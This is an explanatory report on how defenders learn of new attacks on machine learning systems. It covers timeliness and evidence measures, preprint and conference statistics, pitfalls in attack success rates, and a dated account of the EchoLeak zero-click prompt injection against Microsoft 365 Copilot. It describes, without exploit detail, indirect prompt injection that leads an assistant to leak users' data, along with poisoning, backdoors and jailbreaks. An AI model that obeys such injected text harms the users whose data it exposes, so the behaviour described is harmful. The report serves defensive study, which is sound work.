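# Sources of early warning about new attacks on machine learning systems

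## What counts as an early warning, and how to measure one

In computer security, an early warning is a report from which defenders learn of a way to attack their systems before attackers use it on them. Defenders of ordinary software have had such reports for decades. Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from training data rather than follow rules a programmer wrote, are also open to attacks that ordinary software is not, and people learn of those attacks through partly different channels.

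An attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate act that makes such a system misbehave, leak or stop working, through its inputs, its data, the model or the supporting software. New attacks become public through six kinds of source:

- Academic researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, and present their work at conferences.
- Independent researchers look for flaws in products, report them to the vendor and usually publish once a fix is out.
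- Security firms, AI companies and government agencies describe attacks that they have caught in use.
- Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) pass threat information among the firms of one sector, such as banking or health care.
- Public catalogues collect known flaws and techniques as numbered entries.
- Standards working groups write shared definitions, tests and requirements.

A reader with limited time has to decide which of these to follow. Three measures help with that: timeliness, evidence quality and relevance.

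### The main classes of attack

Much of the common vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misread it. Cruder methods also work. US federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of the identity service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

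Poisoning means tampering with the data or the model during training so that the model later misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to shift its spam filter so that it would let their later malicious mail through.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A competitor might query a paid prediction service many times and train an imitation on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks on the original model, since a good copy gives the attacker inside knowledge of it.

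Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The attacker may type the text in directly. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and a sentence on the page makes the assistant send the user's private data to a stranger.

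A malicious model file contains code that runs on the victim's computer when someone loads the model. The attack works because people often download models instead of training their own. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists four such files from two repositories on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The list draws on investigations by the security firm ReversingLabs. The paper adds that documented cases are few and coverage is very limited.

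The last class is flaws in the supporting libraries, servers and databases around a model. A bug in the program that serves a model over the internet might let an outsider read the server's files without attacking the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary security taxonomies, so an operator who follows only the machine learning literature will miss these attacks.

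### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Many reports of "AI threats" concern criminals who use AI as a tool against ordinary targets, rather than attacks on AI systems. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used the company's Claude models to develop malware. This information is valuable to anyone who defends a network, but of little help to someone who wants to know whether an attacker could poison or copy their own model.

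Some documents mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. Krawczyk and colleagues aim to review threats to AI systems, but their opening survey starts with AI-written phishing and deepfakes before covering adversarial examples. In October 2026, MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to its general catalogue, ATT&CK. The release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), define neither term.

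A workable test for an attack on a machine learning system is whether the system was the target. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some with masks and some with deepfakes. The deepfake attempts count because they targeted the face recognition model, not because deepfakes are made with AI. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has restricted, is also an attack on the model, but a phishing email that the model then writes is an attack that uses the model.

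The word "deliberate" in the definition also excludes reports of unintended harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, by the count that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. That total is not a count of attacks, because it includes incidents such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a trading algorithm causing a market crash.

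### The stages of an attack's public life

In the usual account, an attack begins as an idea. Someone builds a working demonstration, reports it to the vendor of an affected product and publishes it. Attackers then start using the technique, a catalogue lists it, and eventually a standards body tells organisations to guard against it.

Real attacks often depart from this order, and even ordinary software flaws do. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that a fix came before public disclosure in about 86% of its cases and after it in about 6%. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) counts 106 flaws in Maven, a system for distributing Java software, that appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database before a repaired version existed. Projects that depended on the flawed software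 then waited weeks to months for a fix. In 13 cases the database entry came before the public report of the flaw, so a catalogue is not always late.

Software researchers mostly practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed date. By contrast, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a "zero notification paradigm" in adversarial machine learning, where researchers tended to publish without warning the people who built or used the algorithm.

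Malicious use can also come early. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it through conversation, and the company took it down, all within 24 hours. In an attack of this kind, the first public report comes at almost the same time as the first malicious use.

### Timeliness

Two numbers describe how early a report is:

lead time = date of first known malicious use − date of the report

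reporting lag = date of the report − date of the first report anywhere

In a hypothetical example, a researcher posts a preprint on 10 March 2025 about an attack on an email assistant, and the first known malicious use follows on 8 June. Other sources report the attack between those dates and afterwards.

| Source | Date of report | Reporting lag | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 10 March | 0 days | 90 days |
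| Vendor's advisory | 9 April | 30 days | 60 days |
| Security firm's incident report | 18 June | 100 days | −10 days |
| Catalogue entry | 6 September | 180 days | −90 days |

A negative lead time means that the report came after the first known use. In every row, lag and lead time add up to 90 days, the gap between the first report and the first use, so each extra day of lag shortens the lead time by one day. Lag depends on the starting date, which needs to be stated. If the researcher had told the vendor privately on 9 January and lag were counted from then, every lag would be 60 days longer, but the lead times would not change.

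Both numbers are less certain than they look in the table. The date of first known use is the date when someone detected the attack. If an investigator later finds, in old server logs, that someone used the attack on 24 May, all four lead times shrink by 15 days. Errors aside, new evidence can only move the first use earlier, so a measured lead time is an upper limit on the true one. The size of the overestimate depends on who was watching for attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which dates the exploitation of ordinary software flaws by the first public evidence, finds that attacks on Chinese products come to light later than attacks on other products, but not less often. Such data could make it look as if the defenders of Chinese products had more time.

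The discovery in the logs doesn't change the lags in the example, and the preprint still appears 30 days before the advisory. This makes lag the more reliable number for ranking sources on a single attack. But lags will be wrong if the search misses the first report anywhere. *PACE* (2013) describes a Microsoft Windows flaw that researchers discussed on Twitter and a public mailing list, with working exploit code, months before the main databases had properly classified it. Someone who searched only the databases would have dated the first report months too late and made every later source look faster than it was.

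An attack that nobody has seen in use has no measurable lead time, but leaving such attacks out would bias any average towards those that attackers adopted quickly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* avoids this by including a flaw in the count for a given number of days only if at least that many days have passed since its publication. For early warnings, the equivalent is to ask whether anyone had seen malicious use within a fixed period, such as a year, of the report. That question has an answer for every report at least a year old, though a "no" doesn't rule out use that nobody saw.

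Working attack code does not prove that attackers are using it. According to the same study, attackers never use many flaws that have public exploit code, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

A warning can also influence the attacks it warns about. The study cites research on ordinary software, by Arora and colleagues in 2006 and by Mitra and Ransbotham in 2015, which found that disclosure makes attacks more frequent in the short run and makes them happen sooner. A short lead time may therefore mean that a source spotted a danger just in time, or that its report gave attackers the idea, and readers cannot tell which from the dates alone.

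A report with a negative lead time can still be useful, because the formula measures time to the first known victim anywhere. An organisation that attackers reach a year after that victim has had most of a year to prepare, even if it learned of the attack from the slow catalogue entry.

### Evidence quality

Early reports tend to rest on thinner evidence, so speed needs a second measure beside it. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI-enabled systems, ATLAS, supplies a convenient scale. Since September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it has graded techniques at three levels:

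- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise, meaning a rehearsed attack by friendly testers, or in another demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident against an AI-enabled system.

Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers got past a malware detector and an email protection system, made by the security firms Cylance and Proofpoint respectively. They add that neither demonstration led to attacks in the wild, so both count as "demonstrated" on the three-level scale. The attack on ID.me using wigs counts as "realized".

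The levels record where an attack has worked, not how reliably it works or how often anyone tries it. An attack that succeeds in 99 of 100 laboratory trials is rated feasible, while one that succeeded once against a real company, by luck, is rated realized. MITRE's name for the scale, "technique maturity", makes this easy to forget, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the corresponding filter as a way to prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". To judge reliability, a reader has to look in the original report for the number of trials, the success rate and the product versions tested.

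The scale also grades techniques, which can be broad or narrow. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by using the mathematical optimisation methods that dominate the research literature. Adversarial examples as a class are thus realized, but a preprint with a new optimisation method is still only evidence of feasibility. The 100 cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because any page that fooled the detector outright would not have been among the uncertain samples.

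### Relevance

An early, well-supported report can still be irrelevant to a particular reader. Relevance is how closely an attack's preconditions match the systems the reader runs. Those preconditions are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Four questions, based on the attacker capabilities and knowledge that Vassilev and colleagues set out, cover most of the preconditions.

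- What access does the attacker need? Some attacks require control of training data, of the model or of its source code. A backdoor attack, in which a pattern planted during training later triggers a wrong answer, typically takes control of both the training data and the later inputs. Indirect prompt injection takes only a document or page that the system will read.
- What must the attacker know? White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Black-box attacks assume little or none, and grey-box attacks lie between.
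- How many queries does it take? Recent black-box methods for making adversarial examples typically need fewer than 1,000, which few public services would notice but a tightly metered one might.
- What type of system does it work on? Tay and the Gmail filter both kept learning from incoming data, and the attackers relied on that. A model that its owner trains once and then freezes gives them no such opening.

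An unmet precondition is a reason to give a report lower priority, but not always a reason to discard it. Attackers can craft an adversarial example on a substitute model and use it against a target they cannot inspect, so a white-box attack on an openly available model may threaten a closed one. Model extraction can also give attackers knowledge of the target that they lack.

A report's relevance depends on who is reading it, so unlike lead time or evidence level, it has no single value. It also changes whenever the reader's systems change. For example, a company that gives its chatbot access to the web has reason to revisit old reports of indirect prompt injection that it had rightly ignored.

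## Preprints and research conferences

An academic paper on a new attack can appear first as a preprint and then, often months later, in conference proceedings after other researchers have reviewed it. Preprints therefore give earlier warning but have not yet been through peer review, although that review catches fewer errors than its reputation suggests.

### From preprint to talk

A paper usually goes through these steps:

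1. The authors post a preprint, in most cases on the server arXiv. Moderators there check that it belongs to the field and looks like research, but not whether its results are right.
2. The authors submit the paper to a conference, usually without their names on it.
3. A few reviewers, mostly researchers in the same field, write assessments, and the authors can often reply.
4. The programme committee accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Authors of a rejected paper tend to revise it and try another conference, so the cycle can repeat.
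5. After acceptance, the authors prepare a final version.
6. The conference publishes that version in its proceedings, and one of the authors gives a talk.

Authors can post the preprint at any point in this sequence, or never. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues posted *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) late. The paper is about whether criminals use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change a model's output, and so which changes will fool the model fastest. According to their slides, the idea dates from July 2022. They posted the preprint on 29 December, only 41 days before the talk on 8 February 2023.

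Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed people who build machine learning systems. They posted the results that November as a preprint, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), nine months before presenting the work at USENIX Security in August 2024. By then, the survey answers were more than a year old. Preprints can change after posting. The arXiv text of this one cites a 2024 document from the Council of the European Union, so Grosse and colleagues must have revised it.

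### The conferences and their calendar

Computer security has four leading conferences: USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The table below compares them using two studies. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *TopVenues*, built a database of security papers and searched for preprints of those from 2024 and 2025. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 literature reviews as attacks or defences. The last column comes from Zhang, and the others come from Barbieri and colleagues.

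| Conference | Month | Papers, 2024–2025 | With a matching preprint | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS | February | 351 | 31.1% | 2.33 |
| IEEE S&P | May | 516 | 29.7% | 3.00 |
| USENIX Security | August | 857 | 28.4% | 3.50 |
| ACM CCS | October | 813 | 29.2% | 1.95 |

The meetings fall two to four months apart, so a batch of reviewed papers comes out about once a quarter.

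The large machine learning conferences also publish attack research. ICLR meets in spring, ICML in July and NeurIPS in December. Zhang counted slightly fewer attack papers than defence papers at all three, with ratios of 0.95 at ICLR, 0.84 at ICML and 0.82 at NeurIPS. The computer vision conferences had far more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios of 4.64 at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV. ICLR also puts submissions online anonymously during review, so an attack can become public months before the conference even if its authors never post a preprint.

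The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in February 2023, covers only this field and is a good place to look for criticism of its methods. The conference has included work by Apruzzese and colleagues and two of the reviews that Zhang draws on, one about pitfalls in testing black-box attacks and one about flawed attack research on language models. Hacker conferences, where independent researchers show flaws in products, have different rules.

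### What reviewers check

Reviewers ask whether an attack is new, whether its threat model makes sense and whether the experiments support the claims. They work from the text, to a deadline, and seldom rerun anything. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attack they can imagine, but hold attacks to a much lower standard. When a reviewer suspects a gap in a defence, its authors rarely have time for more tests before the decision.

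A 2023 USENIX Security paper describes an attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests to hide a forbidden one. When the attacker could see the whole access log, the success rate was 77% for the forbidden requests and 100% for the extra ones. With partial knowledge, the rates fell to 70% and 25%, respectively.

Even the partial version assumes a great deal. Eykholt and colleagues put 30% of one week's log at 24,749 requests, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. The attacker also needs the detection model itself, which the hospital's IT staff would normally control. The conference still accepted the paper. One paper can't show how reviewers behave in general, and although Eykholt and colleagues call this one representative, they did not draw a sample.

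There is reason to be strict about proposed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples that ICLR had accepted that year and got around seven of them. Many had only stopped standard attacks from computing useful gradients, so they seemed safe until someone adapted the attack. Reviewers had missed this, but the preprint appeared in February 2018, before the conference met.

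Some conferences add artifact evaluation, which is usually voluntary. After acceptance, authors may submit their code and data, and a separate committee checks that these are available, that they run and, at the highest level, that they reproduce the paper's main results. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that the four security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and found that 51% had released their source code, so readers must take the authors' word for the results in the rest.

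Code can pass its tests and still produce incomplete data. Barbieri and colleagues released their database with 252 automated tests, all of which pass, but they found an error only when one of them compared 200 abstracts with the publishers' pages by hand. Overall, 84% of the abstracts were complete, but only 34.1% of those from USENIX Security were, because the program had copied just the first paragraph of longer abstracts. This error doesn't affect the study's findings on preprints, which rest on titles, authors and dates.

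### How much earlier preprints appear

Barbieri and colleagues compared 2,537 papers from the four conferences with 27,749 preprints that authors had posted in arXiv's cryptography and security category between 2022 and 2026. A preprint counted as a match if it met two conditions. At least one author had to have the same surname and first initial, and the titles had to have a similarity of at least 0.55, where

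similarity = number of words the titles share ÷ number of different words in both titles together

If titles of eight and nine words share seven words, their similarity is 7/10, or 0.7, and they match. If they share only five, their similarity is 5/12, or about 0.42, which is too low for a match.

The study found a preprint for 742 papers, or 29.2%. The median preprint appeared 154 days before the conference, or about five months. A quarter of the preprints appeared less than 47 days before, and a tenth appeared more than 442 days before, or over 14 months. Rejection and resubmission might explain some of the long gaps, though the study did not trace individual papers. A few preprints appeared after the conference date, which Barbieri and colleagues attribute to authors who posted their final version.

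The study found no preprint for the other 70.8%, and for some of these the conference may have been the first public report. The true share could be higher or lower, because the matching rule misses papers whose titles changed a lot before publication and can pair two different papers by coincidence. False matches are probably rare, since 93.7% of the matched pairs had identical titles apart from differences such as capital letters. The dates are also approximate, because the study counts from the first day of the month in which each conference meets.

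Two other limits matter more for attacks on machine learning. The sample covers all of computer security, so most of the papers have nothing to do with machine learning, and the study has no figures for ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. The search also covered only one arXiv category. It could have missed preprints about attacks on language models that were filed under machine learning or computational linguistics, so the study could understate how often this kind of research appears early.

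The database also shows roughly how quickly conferences take up a new subject. A keyword search for the security of large language models, across 11 conferences and survey journals, found one paper from 2021, none from 2022, 10 from 2023, 73 from 2024 and 152 from 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so anyone relying on these venues would have seen little about attacks on such systems in its first year of public use.

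### Choosing which preprints to read

The security category alone receives about 7,000 preprints a year, or 19 a day. Barbieri and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a preprint if at least one author has published at one of the four conferences in an earlier year. They applied it to the 5,185 preprints from 2023, 330 of which later appeared at those conferences.

The filter kept 1,872 preprints, including 298 of the 330. Three numbers describe the result, and they give very different impressions:

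- Recall is the share of the later conference papers that the filter kept: 298/330, or 90%.
- Lift compares the success rate among kept preprints with the rate among all preprints. It is 15.9% against 6.4%, or 2.5 times.
- Relative risk compares kept preprints with discarded ones. It is 15.9% against 0.97%, or 16.5 times.

The relative risk sounds impressive because so few discarded preprints made it to a conference. For someone deciding how much to read, recall and lift are more useful, because together they give the workload:

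share to read = recall ÷ lift = 0.90 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36

The division gives the share of preprints the filter keeps, because the number of later conference papers cancels out. The filter therefore cuts 19 preprints a day to about seven. Stricter versions keep fewer preprints but miss more of the later conference papers.

| Keep a preprint if | Share to read | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| any author has published at the four conferences | 36% | 90% | 2.5 |
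| the last author has | 23% | 72% | 3.2 |
| the first author has | 10% | 42% | 4.1 |
| any author has published at any of the security venues | 46% | 93% | 2.0 |
| an author is on a random list of security authors | 34% | 78% | 2.3 |

The last row is a control, and its figures are fairly close to those in the first. The filter may work largely because it selects people who work in security. Barbieri and colleagues still see a real difference between the two rows, and the main result held up when they repeated the test on preprints from 2022. The data stop with the 2025 proceedings, so the figures could change as more papers from 2023 are published.

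A larger problem is that the filter predicts whether a conference will accept a paper, not whether the attack is dangerous. Conferences select for new and careful work, but a criminal needs only an attack that is cheap and works. The study did not examine whether anyone used the attacks. By design, the filter also drops every preprint from newcomers to these conferences, such as a company engineer who writes up a single alarming flaw. It is safer to use the filter to decide which preprints to read first than to ignore the ones it drops.

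### What an attack success rate shows

Most attack papers report a success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Readers can learn little from this figure unless they know what counted as a success and what access and resources the attacker had.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a model that Google uses to recognise file types. Gmail first checks attachments for known malware, and Magika then helps send each file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. If an attacker can make Magika mistake a PDF for another file type, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change.

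| Conditions | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has the exact model; the file may stop working | 5 | 90% |
| Attacker has the exact model; the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| Attacker has only a similar model, trained separately | 10 | 35% |
| Google's improved model, attacker with large resources | 50 | 20% |

All four rates measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware reached a victim. Nasr and colleagues describe a single demonstration of delivery, in which they sent a malicious PDF from one of their own accounts to another. A headline such as "90% success against Gmail" would therefore be wrong, even though the numbers behind it are accurate.

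Google changed the production model because of this research, so the 90% figure applies to a version that Gmail no longer runs. Any paper about a commercial language model likewise describes an old version once the provider updates the model.

A weak baseline can make an attack look better than it is. For example, membership inference attacks try to work out whether a given text was in a model's training data. If researchers test such an attack on articles from 2022, which the model saw in training, and articles from 2024, which it didn't, the attack might score well just by telling old articles from new ones. The right comparison is with a method that guesses from the date alone, without using the model. According to Zhang, a 2025 review by Meeus and colleagues found weak or flawed evaluation in many papers on membership inference against language models. Zhang also cites a review by Suya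 and colleagues, which reports selective threat models and tests against opponents who never adapt. Neither finding gives an error rate for attack research as a whole.

Some attacks work mainly under favourable conditions. Gradient inversion, for example, targets systems in which several parties train a model together and share only their updates. The attacker tries to reconstruct the private data from those updates. Zhang notes that the attack is often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, whereas real systems usually combine many.

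Small samples add another kind of error. Nine successes in ten trials give a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Ninety successes in a hundred trials narrow the range to between about 82% and 95%.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack on a language model succeeded, because someone has to decide whether the answer to a jailbreak is truly harmful or only sounds that way. Researchers often leave that decision to another language model. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts succeed. If the judge model correctly labels all 10 as successes but also mislabels a fifth of the 90 failures, the count comes to 28, nearly three times the true number. Researchers who rely on such a judge should report how often its labels matched those of human readers.

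Query counts, the usual measure of the effort an attack takes, have a similar weakness. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winners, two specialists, needed only 320 queries but finished on the 42nd and last day. The third-place team was one person who used 608 queries and was done by day 12. A real criminal would probably prefer the third-place approach.

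### Do real attackers use these methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to argue more broadly that academic research on attacks has drifted away from what attackers do. Researchers mostly study mathematical optimisation against a single model, while attackers, in this account, guess, use old tricks and stop when something works.

The logs of the phishing detector discussed earlier contained 100 pages that looked like attempts to fool it. The most common methods were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). The attackers left the company's name out of 16 pages. Phishers have used such tricks against text recognition software for decades.

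Another example is Facebook's defence against spam, which shows that the model may be only a small part of a real system. A post has to get through four layers. The first three look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. Only the last examines the content with the kind of deep learning model that researchers like to attack. Someone who sent thousands of test queries would probably fail at the first layer. Blocked attackers also can't easily tell which layer stopped them, so they don't know what to change.

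Of the 88 papers, 89% tested only deep learning and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where defenders use machine learning against criminals every day, and 20% ran experiments on real systems. The papers date from before the boom in language models, so the percentages may be different now.

The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but journalists and victims rarely use those terms. A blurred logo also doesn't show how the attacker chose the blur, and the researchers concede in the paper that they cannot be certain. On a slide near the end of their talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We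 cannot prove it (yet)."

Later papers often cite the claim. This is circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but rest on one original, and it can make the claim look better supported than it is. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and Nasr and colleagues (2025) both quote it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites Apruzzese and co-authors as support for the statement that nobody has concrete evidence of a gradient-based attack on an intrusion detector. The 2026 paper adds its own arguments that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that its operators don't let strangers query it.

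The claim is also narrower than its fame suggests, because the case studies cover adversarial examples but not poisoning or prompt injection. An attacker can inject a prompt by hiding an instruction in a web page, without computing anything.

### What practitioners' systems allow

Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with machine learning what an outsider could do to their systems. They then compared the answers with the assumptions in research on six types of attack: poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples, model extraction, membership inference and the inference of other facts about the training data.

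Every type of attack was possible against at least some respondents. White-box adversarial examples require access to the model and the ability to feed it inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. The share was 34.6% for adversarial examples that don't require seeing the model, and 35.3% for model extraction. Only 6.6% made their training data accessible to the public.

Research also tends to assume that attackers have more access than these systems would give them. The next table compares the number of queries that published attacks need, according to two earlier reviews, with the number that respondents allow. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer.

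| Number of queries | Papers on black-box adversarial examples | Papers on model extraction | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

Grosse and colleagues stress that most attacks fall in the middle rows, where few real systems do. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. In total, about 24% of the systems allow enough queries for an attack that needs 1,000, and about 29% allow enough for one that needs 100. Up to 44% could allow enough for an attack that needs only a handful. So a new paper that reduces an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 changes little for most operators, while one that presents an attack needing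 only ten deserves more attention.

Poisoning shows a similar pattern. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. About half of the respondents took less than 10% of their data, if any, from public sources. However, 48.1% fine-tune models from third parties, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model without touching the company's own data.

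The survey's answers are self-reported, and most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and the six attacks did not include prompt injection. The percentages are therefore a poor guide for a company that builds its products on someone else's language model.

### Can research warn before attackers act?

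Researchers answer the complaint that nobody uses their attacks by arguing that defenders should not rely on attackers staying ignorant, and that more capable attackers may emerge. On this view, the best time for a warning is after an attack works in research and before any criminal has tried it.

The Gmail study is a fair test of that reply and supports it. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to attack a system that protects real users. They had the exact model because Google had published Magika as open-source software and ran the same version in Gmail. Critics often call this assumption unrealistic, but any outsider could have downloaded the model. Google then deployed a stronger model, and the paper mentions no criminal use of the flaw before that.

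The demonstration depended on conditions that the success rates don't reflect. Gmail's other checks look at file extensions, so the researchers had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs failed to detect. The recipient's computer then had to recognise the file as a PDF without its extension, which the Ubuntu 22 operating system did. Attackers with a PDF that antivirus programs miss might well find an easier way to deliver it. The attack counts as "demonstrated" rather than "realized" on MITRE's scale.

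The study can't show that the warning prevented anything, because nobody knows whether criminals would have found the flaw or used it. The warning also came from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, who had permission and help from the Gmail team. Google learned of the problem first, and everyone else read about it after the fix. Other organisations could still learn from the study, since many security products may contain a component that its makers never designed to resist attack. Magika's developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to do so.

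In practice, a reader needs to know whether attackers can get the model or a closely related one. The 4.1% figure in the survey by Grosse and colleagues may understate how often they can. A company that fine-tunes a public model could truthfully say that outsiders have no access to its version, even though attackers could use the public original as a substitute.

### Why attacks outnumber defences

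Attack papers may be common for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the attacks are. Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works that the 16 literature reviews cite, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives, because an attack paper only has to break one version of one system to count as new, whereas a defence has to hold up against many attacks without making the system slow or inaccurate, and a later paper can still refute it.

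The overall ratio depends a good deal on which reviews are included. Adding up Zhang's counts for each review, without removing duplicates, gives 1.4 attack papers per defence paper. The ratio falls to 1.1 if one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and five defences, is excluded, and rises to 1.9 if one on provable defences, with 19 attacks and 162 defences, is excluded instead.

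There is better evidence that the four security conferences publish more attack papers than defence papers. Apruzzese and colleagues counted every relevant paper from three years instead of relying on citations, and classed 72% as attacks, or about 2.6 for each defence. That is within the range Zhang found for the same conferences.

Reviewers may prefer attack papers, or researchers may simply submit more of them. Neither count can separate these explanations; only acceptance rates for both kinds of paper could. The imbalance is not necessarily a fault. Zhang discusses the view that a young field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, and accepts it for some areas. This view is less convincing for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for more than a decade.

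The large number of published attacks is useful for early warning, but it may lead a reader to conclude that no protection exists. Companies have little reason to publish their defences, and Zhang points out that some may be in use without ever appearing in a paper. When an attack paper reports that existing defences fail, the claim usually covers only published defences.

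## Independent researchers, bug bounties and coordinated disclosure

Many people who look for flaws in AI products work outside universities, either for security firms or on their own. They usually tell the vendor first and give it time to repair the flaw before the public learns of it. This delays public warnings, but most of them describe an attack that has already worked on a named product.

### From discovery to publication

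Under coordinated disclosure, a report typically goes through these steps:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and builds a demonstration of it.
2. The researcher reports it to the vendor through a web form, an email address or a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports.
3. The vendor's security team carries out triage. It checks whether the flaw is real, whether the company's policy covers it and how severe it is.
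4. Both sides keep the flaw from the public for a time, which is called an embargo.
5. The vendor repairs the product.
6. The vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and what customers should do about it. Often a CVE record comes out with it, which is a public entry with a unique number for one software vulnerability.
7. The researcher publishes the details in a blog post or a talk.

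The best-known hacker conferences for talks on new attacks are Black Hat and DEF CON, both held in Las Vegas every August. Review boards choose the talks from proposals and don't require a full, peer-reviewed paper. A live demonstration is good evidence that an attack works on a product, but the audience seldom learns how often the attack fails. Speakers submit proposals months ahead, so a talk in August may concern a flaw found the previous winter.

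Jailbreaks often bypass coordinated disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people post many of them on social media, partly because the official channels are hard to find. The vendor, other users and attackers then all learn of the jailbreak at the same time, with no reporting lag. But nobody has checked the claim. A screenshot may show the one attempt in fifty that worked, and the vendor may have blocked the jailbreak by the time anyone else tries it.

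### EchoLeak, a case with dates

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word and other Office programs. An attacker could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak private data it had access to, such as the employee's chat history or internal files. The employee didn't have to click on anything, so security researchers call it a "zero-click" attack.

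The start-up Aim Security found the flaw after about three months of reverse-engineering Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives Aim's account of what followed. The exact dates below come from the CVE record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
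| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the CVE number |
| April | Microsoft tries a first fix |
| May | Microsoft discovers further problems around the flaw |
| 11 June | Aim's findings, the news article and the CVE record all appear |
| 14 June | A US government agency records no known exploitation |

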